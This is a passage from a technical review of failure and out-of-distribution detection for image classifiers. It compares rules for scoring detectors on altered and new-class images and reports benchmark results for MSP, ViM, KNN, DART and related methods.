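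Changing the classifier's training has had modest effects too. Zeng and colleagues tuned the text prompts of CLIP with 16 images per class. They cut several random crops from each image, treated the one least like its class as an artificial hard case, and trained the model not to assign it to any class. Ordinary tuning had already reduced the share of wrong answers that were kept to 69.4%, and the artificial cases lowered it by less than two more percentage points. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) studies classifiers that combine several kinds of input and adds a separate classifier for each kind. It reports that a drop in confidence is much more common among wrong answers than right ones.

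The largest improvement comes from training a second model to predict the classifier's errors. ViLU takes CLIP's representations of the image and of the predicted class's text, along with a blend of the text representations for all classes, weighted by their relevance to the image. A small network, trained on images where CLIP was known to be right or wrong, then estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. Because its input includes the competing classes, it can learn, for example, that container ships and ocean liners are easy to confuse. Across 13 datasets, ViLU lowered the average share of wrong answers kept from 71% to 30%, and on ImageNet it beat CLIP's own confidence with only 2.5% of the training data.

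Those results come from a ViLU trained separately for each dataset. When Lafon and colleagues trained it on a large collection of captioned web images and tested it on 12 other datasets, it let through 68.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 70.5% for CLIP's own confidence. Their figures show it doing worse than CLIP on four of the 12, although they write that it did better on all of them. For photographs of car models, it let through 84% of wrong answers, compared with 73% for CLIP. A developer who wants the larger gain from training on each dataset needs labelled images from the task, and those can't include new classes that nobody has thought of.

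## Whether a detector should reject altered images of known classes

Suppose a classifier that knows the class "beagle" receives three images of the same beagle: an ordinary photograph, a blurred copy of it and a pencil sketch. It labels the photograph and the blurred copy correctly but calls the sketch a basset. Researchers have used three different rules for what the detector should then do:

| Image | Classifier's answer | Reject all altered images | Keep all altered images | Keep only right answers |
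|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Beagle | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Blurred copy | Beagle | Reject | Keep | Keep |
| Sketch | Basset | Reject | Keep | Reject |

Hsu and colleagues used the reject-all rule in 2020 for Generalized ODIN, a detector that needs no examples of new classes. The keep-all rule comes from full-spectrum evaluation, which Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed in 2022. The rule of keeping only correctly classified images applies the correctness-based standard to altered images. If a better classifier labelled the sketch "beagle", only the last of the three columns would change.

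### What each rule is good for

The best argument for rejecting all altered images is that nobody has checked the classifier on them. A developer who measures 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs has no reason to expect 80% on sketches. Rejecting altered images can also warn an operator that a camera lens is slowly fogging up before the classifier starts to fail. The rule therefore suits equipment approved only for specified conditions, and the monitoring of the cameras themselves. Someone still has to decide how much blur makes an image "altered", and Guérin and colleagues had the same difficulty with their brightened photographs.

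The argument for accepting all altered images of known classes is that a blurred beagle is still a beagle, and a good classifier should cope with it. A detector that rejects the image has reacted to the blur rather than the animal. ImageNet-OOD reports that detectors react more to changes like this than to new classes. Botanists looking for new species would want this rule, which also keeps the answer key for scoring detectors fixed. Under it, whoever trains the classifier has to deal with its wrong answers on altered images.

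Someone who has to use a classifier as it is needs to know which of its answers to accept, so a detector that keeps only the right answers suits this user. In *OODBench*, a set of tests for vision-language models, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe recent research as moving in this direction, from finding new categories to detecting failures.

### How Averly and Chao compare the rules

Averly and Chao make the most detailed case for the correctness rule. They label each test image "keep" if the classifier gets it right and "reject" otherwise, as in the human-centric evaluation, but they use these labels to relate the three rules to one another and to measure detection separately on ordinary, altered and new-class images.

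They point out that the two older rules are special cases of theirs, which keeps only the images the classifier labels correctly. If the classifier labelled every ordinary image correctly and every altered image wrongly, their rule would reject all altered images. If it labelled both kinds perfectly, their rule would keep them all. This is a remark and not a formal theorem, but it follows directly from the labels.

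Real classifiers meet neither condition. The most accurate one tested classified 81% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. The closest match is ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. Its accuracy there is 0.0%, so the reject-all rule and the correctness rule give the same result for every altered image. That accuracy results from how Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the set.

The main experiments use six classifiers: ResNets of three depths, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, the transformer ViT-B/16, and a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on captioned images with no further training on ImageNet. The altered images come from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The new classes come from eight sets, including iNaturalist, Textures and SSB-hard. The five detectors are MSP, the highest logit, the energy score, ViM and GradNorm. Averly and Chao left out ReAct because it can change the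 classifier's answers, which would also change which images a detector should keep.

### Why a robust classifier can look worse

Their first experiment applies the reject-all rule. They set MSP's threshold to keep 95% of all ordinary images, right or wrong, and counted how many altered images it kept as well. Under this rule, a lower share is better. The table includes two larger CLIP networks that they tested later:

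| Classifier | ImageNet-Sketch: right | ImageNet-Sketch: kept | ImageNet-R: right | ImageNet-R: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.2% | 68.9% | 33.1% | 84.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 65.7% | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.4% | 60.1% | 44.0% | 54.2% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 78.4% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.2% | 83.7% | 77.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.6% | 87.4% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

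The CLIP ResNet-50 labels far more of the drawings and sketches correctly than the ordinary ResNet-50, yet under the reject-all rule it looks like the worse basis for a detector. The largest CLIP network has the worst figure on ImageNet-R, where MSP keeps 96.1% of the images, slightly more than the 95% it keeps of ordinary photographs. But the network labels 87.7% of them correctly, so rejecting the ImageNet-R images would discard mostly correct answers.

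CLIP's poor figures are partly a penalty for being right, but MSP is also a weak safeguard for the CLIP ResNet-50. It keeps 92.3% of the images in ImageNet-R, while the network classifies only 60.6% correctly. MSP must therefore keep wrong answers for at least 31.7% of the images, which is four-fifths of all the network's wrong answers on that set. The reject-all rule can't separate this weakness from the effect of the network's better accuracy.

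More accurate classifiers do not always keep more altered images. Among the three classifiers in the table that were trained only to recognise ImageNet classes, the most accurate one keeps the fewest, though the trend is reversed among the CLIP networks. This weakens any general claim that the reject-all rule penalises robustness, but the objection to the rule doesn't depend on that claim. ViT-B/16 labels 44% of ImageNet-R correctly, and a detector that followed the rule would withhold all of those correct answers.

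Accepting every altered image of a known class works no better on the same figures, because the detector would then pass the 64% of ImageNet-R images that ResNet-50 misclassifies.

### Ordinary, altered and new-class images measured separately

For the remaining experiments, Averly and Chao set the threshold to keep 95% of the ordinary images that the classifier labels correctly.

MSP was the best of the five detectors at rejecting misclassified ordinary images with every classifier. With ResNet-50, it still accepted 61.7% of them, compared with 70.7% for the highest logit, 74.9% for energy, 78.7% for ViM and 89.6% for GradNorm. More accurate classifiers generally made the task easier. The ResNet-50 with the newer training recipe was an exception, since its accuracy was 81% instead of 76% but MSP accepted 66.5% of its mistakes. Averly and Chao suspect that some of the recipe's training tricks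 make the network more overconfident.

For altered images they report F1, with recall now meaning the share of right answers that the detector keeps. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R:

| Detector | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 34.2% | 69.8% |
| Highest logit | 51.0% | 5.0% | 63.8% |
| ViM | 47.5% | 4.2% | 61.4% |
| Energy score | 46.4% | 4.2% | 60.4% |
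| GradNorm | 86.0% | 64.1% | 57.5% |

MSP has the highest F1 here, as it generally did on altered images, though not with every classifier and test set. Whether it is the best choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Out of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 gets 362 right. MSP accepts about 311 of those right answers along with 218 wrong ones, so 41% of the answers the user sees are wrong. The energy score accepts only 168 right answers but just 27 wrong ones, which lowers that share to 14%. A cautious user might well prefer energy, or MSP with a stricter threshold.

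Averly and Chao also found that F1 rises with the classifier's accuracy on altered images. They welcome this because it suggests that making a classifier more robust also makes its mistakes easier to detect. But some of the rise would occur even if the detector rejected nothing. Such a detector has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the accuracy a, so its F1 is 2a / (1 + a). On ImageNet-R that is 53% for ResNet-50 and 75% for the CLIP ResNet-50. MSP reaches 69.8% and 80.3%, so it adds about 17 points for the less robust network and only 5 for the more robust one.

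The hardest images to tell apart were altered images that the classifier labeled correctly and ordinary images that it labeled incorrectly. Both tend to get middling scores, but a detector has to accept the first kind and reject the second. MSP separated the two groups much better than the other detectors compared.

No detector was consistently best on new classes. More accurate classifiers usually helped, but again not with the newer ResNet-50 recipe, and not with GradNorm, which did worse with stronger networks. The threshold also mattered a great deal. When it was set to keep 95% of all ordinary images, MSP with ResNet-50 accepted an average of 66% of new-class images over the eight sets, and GradNorm accepted 49%. When it was set to keep 95% of only the correctly classified ordinary images, these figures fell to 49% and 46%. MSP gained most because, like the invented detector A, it gives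 misclassified images low scores.

Since no detector did best on all three kinds of image, Averly and Chao suggest combining MSP with another detector. They didn't test a combination, but SIRC and double scoring are similar to what they suggest.

### Recent detectors under the keep-all rule

Some researchers still use the keep-all rule, which makes detectors look much weaker. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tested more than 20 detectors under this rule. The paper's own method, RAS, sorts an image's features by size and replaces the largest with the average largest value in the training data, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Images then differ only in the order of their features, and RAS computes the energy score from the replaced values.

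These are average AUROCs for ResNet-50 on the five ImageNet test sets of new classes, without and with altered images of known classes:

| Detector | Usual test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 84.0% | 66.7% |
| RAS | 86.6% | 70.3% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| ASH | 89.7% | 76.3% |

All four detectors lose between 13 and 17 points. MSP, at 67.7%, narrowly overtakes the energy score. On SSB-hard, whose new classes are close to the known ones, KNN falls to 43.8% and ViM to 45.9%. Both are worse than guessing, so more often than not they score a photograph of a new class as more familiar than an image of a known one.

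This result matters to a botanist, but it is harder to interpret for someone who wants to stop wrong answers, because the full-spectrum test penalizes a detector for rejecting an altered image even when the classifier has mislabelled it. Some of the lost points may reflect useful rejections, and the AUROC doesn't show how many.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which a detector should keep drawings, sketches and other altered images of 314 ImageNet classes and reject ordinary photographs from the other 686. A detector that reacts to style will reject the altered images and keep the photographs. Most of the CLIP-based detectors tested had an AUROC between 50% and 69%. The paper's own detector reached 79.6% by checking whether an object has the right parts in the right arrangement, such as the body and handle of a basket.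 However, it processes only about 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for a simple CLIP detector.

Both of these tests alter only some of the images, but bad weather affects everything a camera sees, including objects of new classes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applied the same 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to both known and new classes. With a RegNet classifier on ImageNet, MSP's average AUROC fell from 86.9% on clean images to 72.8% on corrupted ones. ViM fell from 87.6% to 30.3%, and KNN from 75.9% to 37.8%. ViM and KNN compare each image with stored information about the training photographs, and that information no longer fits once every image is corrupted.

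Their own detector, DART, uses the incoming images instead. It maintains two average feature vectors, one for images it takes to be of known classes and one for those it takes to be new, and updates both with every batch. MSP provides the first rough division. At a given layer of the network, an image's score is

Score = 1 − d_known / (d_known + d_new)

where d_known and d_new are its distances to the two averages. DART then averages the scores from several layers, because blur and noise damage different layers. Its AUROC was 96.1% on clean images and 89.1% on corrupted ones.

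DART depends on a suitable stream of images. In the main tests, half of every batch came from new classes, all from a single dataset. When the researchers mixed all five new-class datasets, the AUROC fell to 68.1%. They consider such a mixture unlikely in practice, since a car may encounter an unfamiliar vehicle but won't suddenly encounter satellite photographs. They also report that DART still works when only 1% of images are new, provided it starts from good initial averages. DART follows the keep-all rule, so a high score doesn't mean the classifier labels the corrupted images correctly.

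### Flagging only the shifts that do harm

Another approach is to look for alterations but ignore those that don't matter to the classifier. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine two ingredients: how the classifier's output f changes as the image changes, and how common an image like this is in the training data, written as a density p. Their basic score is

T(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

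The gradient ∇f(x) shows which small changes to the image would alter the output most. The gradient ∇log p(x) points towards more typical images, and a separately trained generative model estimates it. Δf(x) is the sum of the second derivatives of f. Under mild conditions, T averages zero over the training distribution. If the test images follow another density q, the average becomes

−E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x) / p(x))]

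so a shift has an effect only if it goes in a direction that changes the output.

Kozyra and Reinert illustrate this with points in a plane. The training points follow a standard normal distribution, and a small network learns to predict x₂ − x₁. They then move the test points a distance of 10 in various directions. Moving them along (1, 1) raises both coordinates equally, so the correct answer does not change. For the exact function f = x₂ − x₁, the score is T = x₁ − x₂, which averages 0 after a move along (1, 1) and 14.1 after a move along (1, −1). A score based only on density treats the two moves alike. In the experiment, the network's errors and the average score both peaked in the sensitive direction.

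For a classifier of handwritten digits, shifting the digits sideways or up and down hardly affected accuracy, and the average score stayed near zero. Rotating them lowered the accuracy and raised the score.

But a shift can change the output without making it wrong. The exact function x₂ − x₁ is right everywhere in the plane, yet its average score after the move along (1, −1) is 14.1. The network made errors there because it had never seen such points and extrapolated badly. T measures how strongly the shift affects the output, which is a useful warning sign but not a measure of error.

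The evidence is also better for sets of images than for single ones. Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that their guarantees concern averages and don't ensure reliable detection on individual images. On individual corrupted CIFAR-10 images, TASTE had an AUROC of 61.9%, compared with 61.2% for MSP and 62.6% for the energy score. These tests appear to follow the reject-all rule, counting every corrupted image as one to reject, so a detector that successfully ignored harmless corruption would score lower. On new classes with an ImageNet classifier, an extended version of TASTE reached 84.9%, slightly below MSP's 86.6%. Its clearest advantage over MSP was on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. For now, the method looks more promising for noticing that a camera's images have changed harmfully than for deciding about each image.

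### Right answers by luck

The correctness rule requires a detector to keep answers that are right by luck, as with the two dog breeds that a classifier couldn't tell apart. This is more worrying for images unlike anything in the training data. Random guessing can explain few of the right answers on altered ImageNet images, since a random choice among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time and ResNet-50 gets 24.1% of ImageNet-Sketch right. A more likely problem is that the classifier relies on a shortcut that only sometimes gives the right answer.

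Suppose a classifier labels every sketch of a dog a beagle. On 1,000 sketches, 100 for each of ten breeds, it is right about the 100 beagles. Under the correctness rule, a detector that rejects every sketch makes 100 mistakes, because it rejects 100 answers that were right by luck, and a detector that keeps every sketch makes 900. Rejecting them all is therefore better under the rule. But if 600 of the sketches show beagles, rejecting them all makes 600 mistakes and keeping them all makes 400. Keeping them is then better under the rule, even though the classifier's answers have no better basis than before, and a user whose dogs are mostly poodles would get mostly wrong labels.

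If a developer knows the mix of classes and conditions in the real altered images, testing on altered images with the same mix can reduce this risk. Otherwise, the reject-all rule is safer, because it doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy on a few test sketches carrying over to other sketches. The two rules can also be used together, as separate monitors in the scheme of Dario and colleagues.

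## How the ranking of detectors changes, and why

Zhu and colleagues found that the choice between these standards changes which detector comes out best, so it matters to developers. They tested nine detectors on 45 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, from older convolutional networks such as VGG19 to transformers. The detectors were MSP, the energy score, ReAct, GradNorm, KL-Matching, Mahalanobis, KNN, ViM and DICE, which recomputes the classifier's output from only the most influential weights.

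Their simplest experiment used the usual FPR95 and changed only which validation images a detector had to keep. They used a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. MSP's FPR95 was 27.54 percentage points worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted, but 16.55 points better when only the correctly classified ones did. As with the invented detector A, leaving out the misclassified images let MSP use a much higher threshold.

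### Average error rates on eight test sets

For the main experiments they used the detection error rate (DER), averaged over four sets of known classes and four of new ones. DER99 uses a looser threshold than DER95. These are the averages for four of the classifiers, in percent:

| Detector | ResNet-50, DER99 | ResNet-50, DER95 | SENet154, DER99 | Swin-B, DER99 | ViT-B/16, DER99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
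| MSP | 31.59 | 22.14 | 28.71 | 25.85 | 24.85 |
| KL-Matching | 34.43 | 21.81 | 25.29 | 25.78 | 23.95 |
| ReAct | 34.76 | 20.92 | 25.12 | 28.47 | 22.58 |
| Energy score | 39.60 | 24.96 | 36.70 | 32.35 | 22.27 |
| ViM | 46.66 | 29.22 | 23.81 | 25.71 | 23.85 |
| GradNorm | 48.40 | 37.33 | 68.06 | 59.88 | 23.05 |
| DICE | 56.80 | 46.90 | 68.40 | 36.90 | 61.72 |
| Mahalanobis | 68.11 | 62.14 | 24.56 | 28.20 | 23.38 |
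| KNN | 69.22 | 63.47 | 24.79 | 29.94 | 24.27 |

With the ResNet-50, MSP ranks first at the looser threshold and ReAct at the stricter one, DER95. ReAct's lead depends on the weight given to new classes. At DER95, it makes the wrong decision on 15.5% of new-class images and 26.3% of known-class images, compared with 20.3% and 24.0% for MSP. Zhu and colleagues weight the two kinds of image equally. If new classes had less than about a third of the weight, MSP would rank first at both thresholds.

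The order changes even more from one classifier to the next. KNN is last with the ResNet-50 but third with SENet154, a large convolutional network, where it beats MSP by 3.92 points. (Zhu and colleagues give KNN's lead as 4.9 points in their text, but in their table that is ViM's lead.) GradNorm is next to last with SENet154 and last with Swin-B, but third with ViT-B/16. With that transformer, eight of the nine detectors are within 2.6 points of each other, and MSP is the worst of the eight.

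### Was progress overestimated?

The table strongly supports Zhu and colleagues' view that the classifier is part of the method. They also conclude that no detector consistently beats MSP by a significant margin, and that the field may therefore have overestimated five years of progress. The finding about MSP is true as worded, but a developer who already has a classifier only needs a detector that works well with that classifier.

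Full results are available for eight classifiers. MSP has the lowest average DER99 with three of them (VGG19, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2) and the lowest DER95 with only MobileNetV2. With one of the other five, Mahalanobis beats MSP by 8.8 points at DER99. That is a large gain, but a developer could discover it in advance only by testing on images like those the system will receive.

MSP ranks first on DER99 with three of the eight classifiers, and these appear to be the three least accurate. MSP's ranking is probably related to accuracy. On ordinary validation images alone, MSP has the lowest DER99 with all eight classifiers, so its strength is catching misclassified images of known classes. A more accurate classifier produces fewer of these, so the ranking depends more on the new-class sets.

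ViM's win with SENet154 fits this account. It lets through 12.6% of Textures images and 10.5% of iNaturalist images, compared with 35.6% and 22.5% for MSP. The two are almost level on Places, and MSP is ahead on validation images.

KL-Matching was the most dependable rival to MSP, though Zhu and colleagues don't single it out. Averaged over the eight classifiers, its DER99 is 31.6%, about the same as MSP's 31.5%, and its DER95 is 22.5%, compared with MSP's 23.4%. But KL-Matching dates from 2019, so its good results are little evidence in favor of the detectors that came after it.

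Some of the worst figures may reflect the implementation more than the method. With the ResNet-50, KNN let through 96% of iNaturalist images at the DER95 threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of only 44% on iNaturalist for OpenOOD's version of KNN, also on a ResNet-50. The choice of images used to set the threshold is unlikely to explain the gap. Karmacharya and colleagues used validation images, while Zhu and colleagues used training images. Training images usually lie closer to one another than new images do, so Zhu and colleagues' threshold should let through fewer images.

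### The effect of training

How a network is trained can change the ranking of detectors, even when the architecture stays the same. Zhu and colleagues tested eight ResNet-50s with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Small alterations made little difference to detection, but large ones did considerable harm. At strength ε = 1, MSP's DER99 was 15.32 points worse than with an ordinary ResNet-50, though MSP was still about the best detector on most of these networks. Strong adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, so the additional wrong answers probably account for part of the increase.

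Distillation trains a network to imitate the outputs of another. It improved MSP on all the distilled networks tested, but its effect on other detectors was inconsistent. KNN's DER99 was 26.95 points better with a distilled ResNet-50 than with the ordinary one, but 8.96 points worse with a distilled DeiT-B, a transformer.

Other training recipes also changed the order. GradNorm beat ViM after training with added noise but lost to it after training with AutoAugment, which alters the training images automatically. ViM's performance didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. It worked better with ResNet-101 than with the smaller ResNet-50 or the larger ResNet-152.

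### Keeping everything and rejecting everything

An average DER of 31.59% can be compared with the DERs of two trivial detectors, one that keeps every image and one that rejects every image. On a known-class set, the first has a DER equal to the classifier's error rate, and the second has a DER equal to the classifier's accuracy. On a new-class set, the first has a DER of 100% and the second has a DER of 0%.

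Zhu and colleagues don't report either, but their tables contain enough to estimate both for the ResNet-50. At the DER99 threshold, Mahalanobis and KNN let through more than 99% of the images from iNaturalist, Places and SUN, so they evidently rejected very little. Their DERs on the known-class sets should therefore be close to the classifier's error rates. Averaging the two gives an accuracy of about 74% on the validation set, 50% on ImageNet-C, 61% on ImageNet-V2 and 37% on ImageNet-R. Rejecting everything then has an average DER of

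(74 + 50 + 61 + 37 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 8 ≈ 28%

and keeping everything has one of about 72%. This table compares them with MSP, in percent:

| Test images | Keep everything | Reject everything | MSP, DER99 | MSP, DER95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 26 | 74 | 18.8 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 50 | 50 | 25.3 | 23.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 39 | 61 | 24.4 | 23.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 63 | 37 | 31.6 | 28.8 |
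| New classes (four sets) | 100 | 0 | 38.2 | 20.3 |
| Average of all eight sets | 72 | 28 | 31.6 | 22.1 |

Rejecting everything beats all nine detectors at DER99, including MSP, the best of them. At DER95, only MSP, KL-Matching, ReAct and the energy score do better than rejecting everything. With the less accurate MobileNetV2, the same estimate for rejecting everything is about 25%, which is lower than any of the nine detectors achieves at either threshold.

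MSP is still useful, because on each of the four known-class sets it makes far fewer mistakes than rejecting everything and fewer than keeping everything. This is not visible in the average over all sets because half of them contain no image worth keeping. On the known-class sets alone, the average DER is 56% for rejecting everything and 25% for MSP at DER99.

A detector can therefore lower its average just by rejecting more images. Nearly all of MSP's improvement from DER99 to DER95 comes from the new-class sets. Two detectors at the same 95% or 99% threshold can also reject different shares of the test images, because that percentage is measured on training images. A difference between their averages may therefore partly reflect how strict each detector is.

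Averages over only new-class sets also depend on which sets are included. Karmacharya and colleagues propose SAID, which rewrites the activations of several layers as a small number of active features and compares them with the average for the predicted class. With a ResNet-50, SAID has the best average AUROC over eight new-class sets, at 89.6% against 89.3% for ViM. But three of the eight are handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and a COVID dataset, none of which looks much like ImageNet. On the other five, which are OpenOOD's usual ImageNet test sets, the highest logit leads with 84.3% and SAID has 84.0%. With a transformer, SAID leads on both the eight sets and the five. Karmacharya and colleagues don't compare SAID with MSP or test whether it catches wrong answers on known classes.

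### A test set without a change of style

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, investigated why newer detectors beat MSP at finding new classes but not at finding wrong answers. They suspected that the test sets were the cause. Most new-class images come from sources other than ImageNet and look different in ways unrelated to their class, so a detector could do well by detecting the difference in style.

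They built ImageNet-OOD to remove this difference as far as possible. Its images come from the larger ImageNet, which has about 21,000 categories and was the source of the standard 1,000 classes, so the photographs were collected in the same way. The difficulty is that many of those categories overlap with the 1,000. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore removed candidates in several steps:

1. They removed the 1,000 classes themselves, along with every broader or narrower category in WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy behind ImageNet. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes the known class "ice cream".
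2. They removed everything under "organism", because WordNet's links between living things are incomplete. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't connect the two.
3. They removed categories that a classifier might reasonably treat as a variety of a known class. A network that separates dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat is new to it.
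4. They inspected the remaining candidates by eye and left out those that people can't reliably tell from a known class, such as violas and violins.

In the last step, the researchers compared only categories with the same direct parent in WordNet, such as "microwave" and "oven". This left 13,831 pairs, instead of the more than five million needed to check each of 5,074 candidates against every known class. After about 20 hours of selection and a six-hour final review, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

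The resulting test of new classes is cleaner but narrower. It has no animal or plant classes, so it can't show how a detector would treat an unfamiliar species.

### What the newer detectors react to

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used this set to compare a change of class with a change of style. For the change of style, they used ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of known classes. They measured the distance from each image in both sets to the most similar ImageNet photograph, using features from a separate network trained without labels. They then divided each set into 100 groups by distance and calculated how well detectors on a ResNet-50 separated each group from ordinary ImageNet images.

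At the same distance, the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. For the energy score, straight lines fitted to the results started at an AUROC of about 86% for the renditions and 77% for the new classes. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for the energy score, but they did for MSP. The result depends on how well the separate network's distances match real differences between images, but all the detectors were tested on the same groups.

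They also give the example of a photograph of an ostrich. The ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and the photograph's MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct scores were all higher than those of 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When they zoomed in on the ostrich, the label was still correct and the confidence was 98%, higher than for 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But the energy score was higher than for only 83.7% of those images, the ViM score for 61.6% and the ReAct score for 61.4%.

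This sensitivity would do no harm if the detectors reacted only to altered images that the classifier gets wrong, and a ResNet-50 does get most of ImageNet-R wrong. Another of their measurements addresses this. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many correctly classified images it rejected as well:

| Detector | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
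| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Highest logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy score | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

On ordinary photographs, MSP, the highest logit and the energy score perform nearly equally. On altered photographs, every other detector in the table rejects many more correct predictions than MSP does, but MSP still rejects about half of the correct predictions on ImageNet-C.

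The last check uses untrained networks, whose weights are random. No image can be more familiar than another to such a network, so a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 50%. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s. The AUROC was near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged blurred images as unfamiliar and scored noisy images as more familiar than clean ones. Two other architectures gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them.

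The check shows that simple properties of an image, such as sharpness, can change these scores without any learning. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because training evidently changes what the scores respond to. The renditions in ImageNet-R tended to score as familiar on the random networks, but they score as unfamiliar with detectors on a trained network.

### Where the gain on new classes comes from

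Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. They scored each detector twice. For the first score, it had to keep all ImageNet validation images and reject new classes. For the second, it had to keep only the correctly classified validation images and reject everything else. These are the average AUROCs, in percent, with OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD as the new classes:

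| Detector | Keep all, OpenImage-O | Keep all, ImageNet-OOD | Keep right only, OpenImage-O | Keep right only, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 90.0 | 86.9 |
| Highest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 89.2 | 84.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 79.9 | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 88.3 | 81.0 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 80.4 | 65.7 |
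| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 65.9 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 68.7 | 55.0 |

Max-Cosine is a variant of the highest logit that ignores the length of the feature vector. ReAct does much worse here than in most other studies, possibly because its recommended settings don't suit all 13 networks.

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points at finding new classes. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH falls slightly behind MSP, and even the best detector beats MSP by less than one point. Some of ASH's advantage on OpenImage-O must therefore have come from differences between the test sets. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked at the images on which the detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tended to reject pictures that look like textures, while ASH tended to reject pictures that contain text. ViM's tendency may also explain its large lead on Textures in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

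In the second task, MSP is the best detector on both sets. On ImageNet-OOD, for example, the highest logit goes from 0.7 points ahead of MSP to 2.8 points behind. The new-class images are the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from the misclassified validation images. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the AUROC for the first task divides into two parts:

AUROC = a × AUROC(right answers against new classes) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong answers against new classes)

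The results for the separate comparisons with ImageNet-OOD are:

| Detector | Right answers against new classes | Wrong answers against new classes | Right answers against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Highest logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy score | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

The highest logit is slightly worse than MSP at separating images of new classes from correctly classified images. It improves on MSP only by scoring misclassified images higher. For a classifier that is 77% accurate, it loses about 0.5 points on correctly classified images and gains about 1.6 on misclassified ones. Xia and Bouganis had found the same for the energy score with different networks and test sets.

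This change helps people who want to find new classes but hurts those who want to stop wrong answers. Newer detectors lose much of their lead under a correctness-based evaluation because of this change and because they reject altered images that the classifier gets right.

### Where the studies agree

The studies' results agree most closely for ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong. MSP was the best detector of these errors for all eight classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' tables, as measured by DER99, and for every classifier that Averly and Chao tested. It was also best or close to best on the ordinary test sets in FD-Shifts. Several of these studies used the ImageNet validation set and some of the same networks, so their results are not fully independent.

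Studies disagree about how much the ranking changes when misclassified images are left out. In Zhu and colleagues' first experiment, MSP gained 44 points on GradNorm. Averly and Chao made the same change with a ResNet-50 and different new-class sets, and MSP gained only about 14 points and stayed slightly behind GradNorm. With Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's ResNet-50, GradNorm trailed MSP even when all validation images counted as ones to keep. Its AUROC was 80.4% against MSP's 84.0% on OpenImage-O, and 73.8% against 79.2% on ImageNet-OOD. The large reversal therefore seems specific to Zhu and colleagues' test sets or implementation, though MSP gains on GradNorm wherever results with and without misclassified images are both available.

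### Stronger classifiers and newer detectors

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are old, and so are the detectors. The best-documented newer detector is Mahalanobis++, which Müller and Hein (2025) tested on 44 ImageNet classifiers. The original Mahalanobis detector assumes that the features of every class scatter around their average in the same pattern. Müller and Hein found that in many networks the length of the feature vector varies far more than this assumption allows. The detector then assigns a small distance to images with short feature vectors and treats them as familiar, regardless of what they show.

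Mahalanobis++ modifies the original Mahalanobis detector by dividing every feature vector by its length before fitting the distributions and before scoring an image. With SwinV2-B, a transformer, this lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Averaged over all 44 classifiers and OpenOOD's five new-class sets, the FPR95 was 52.7% for MSP, 42.5% for the original Mahalanobis detector and 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. For 30 of the 44 classifiers, Mahalanobis++ was the best of all the detectors compared.

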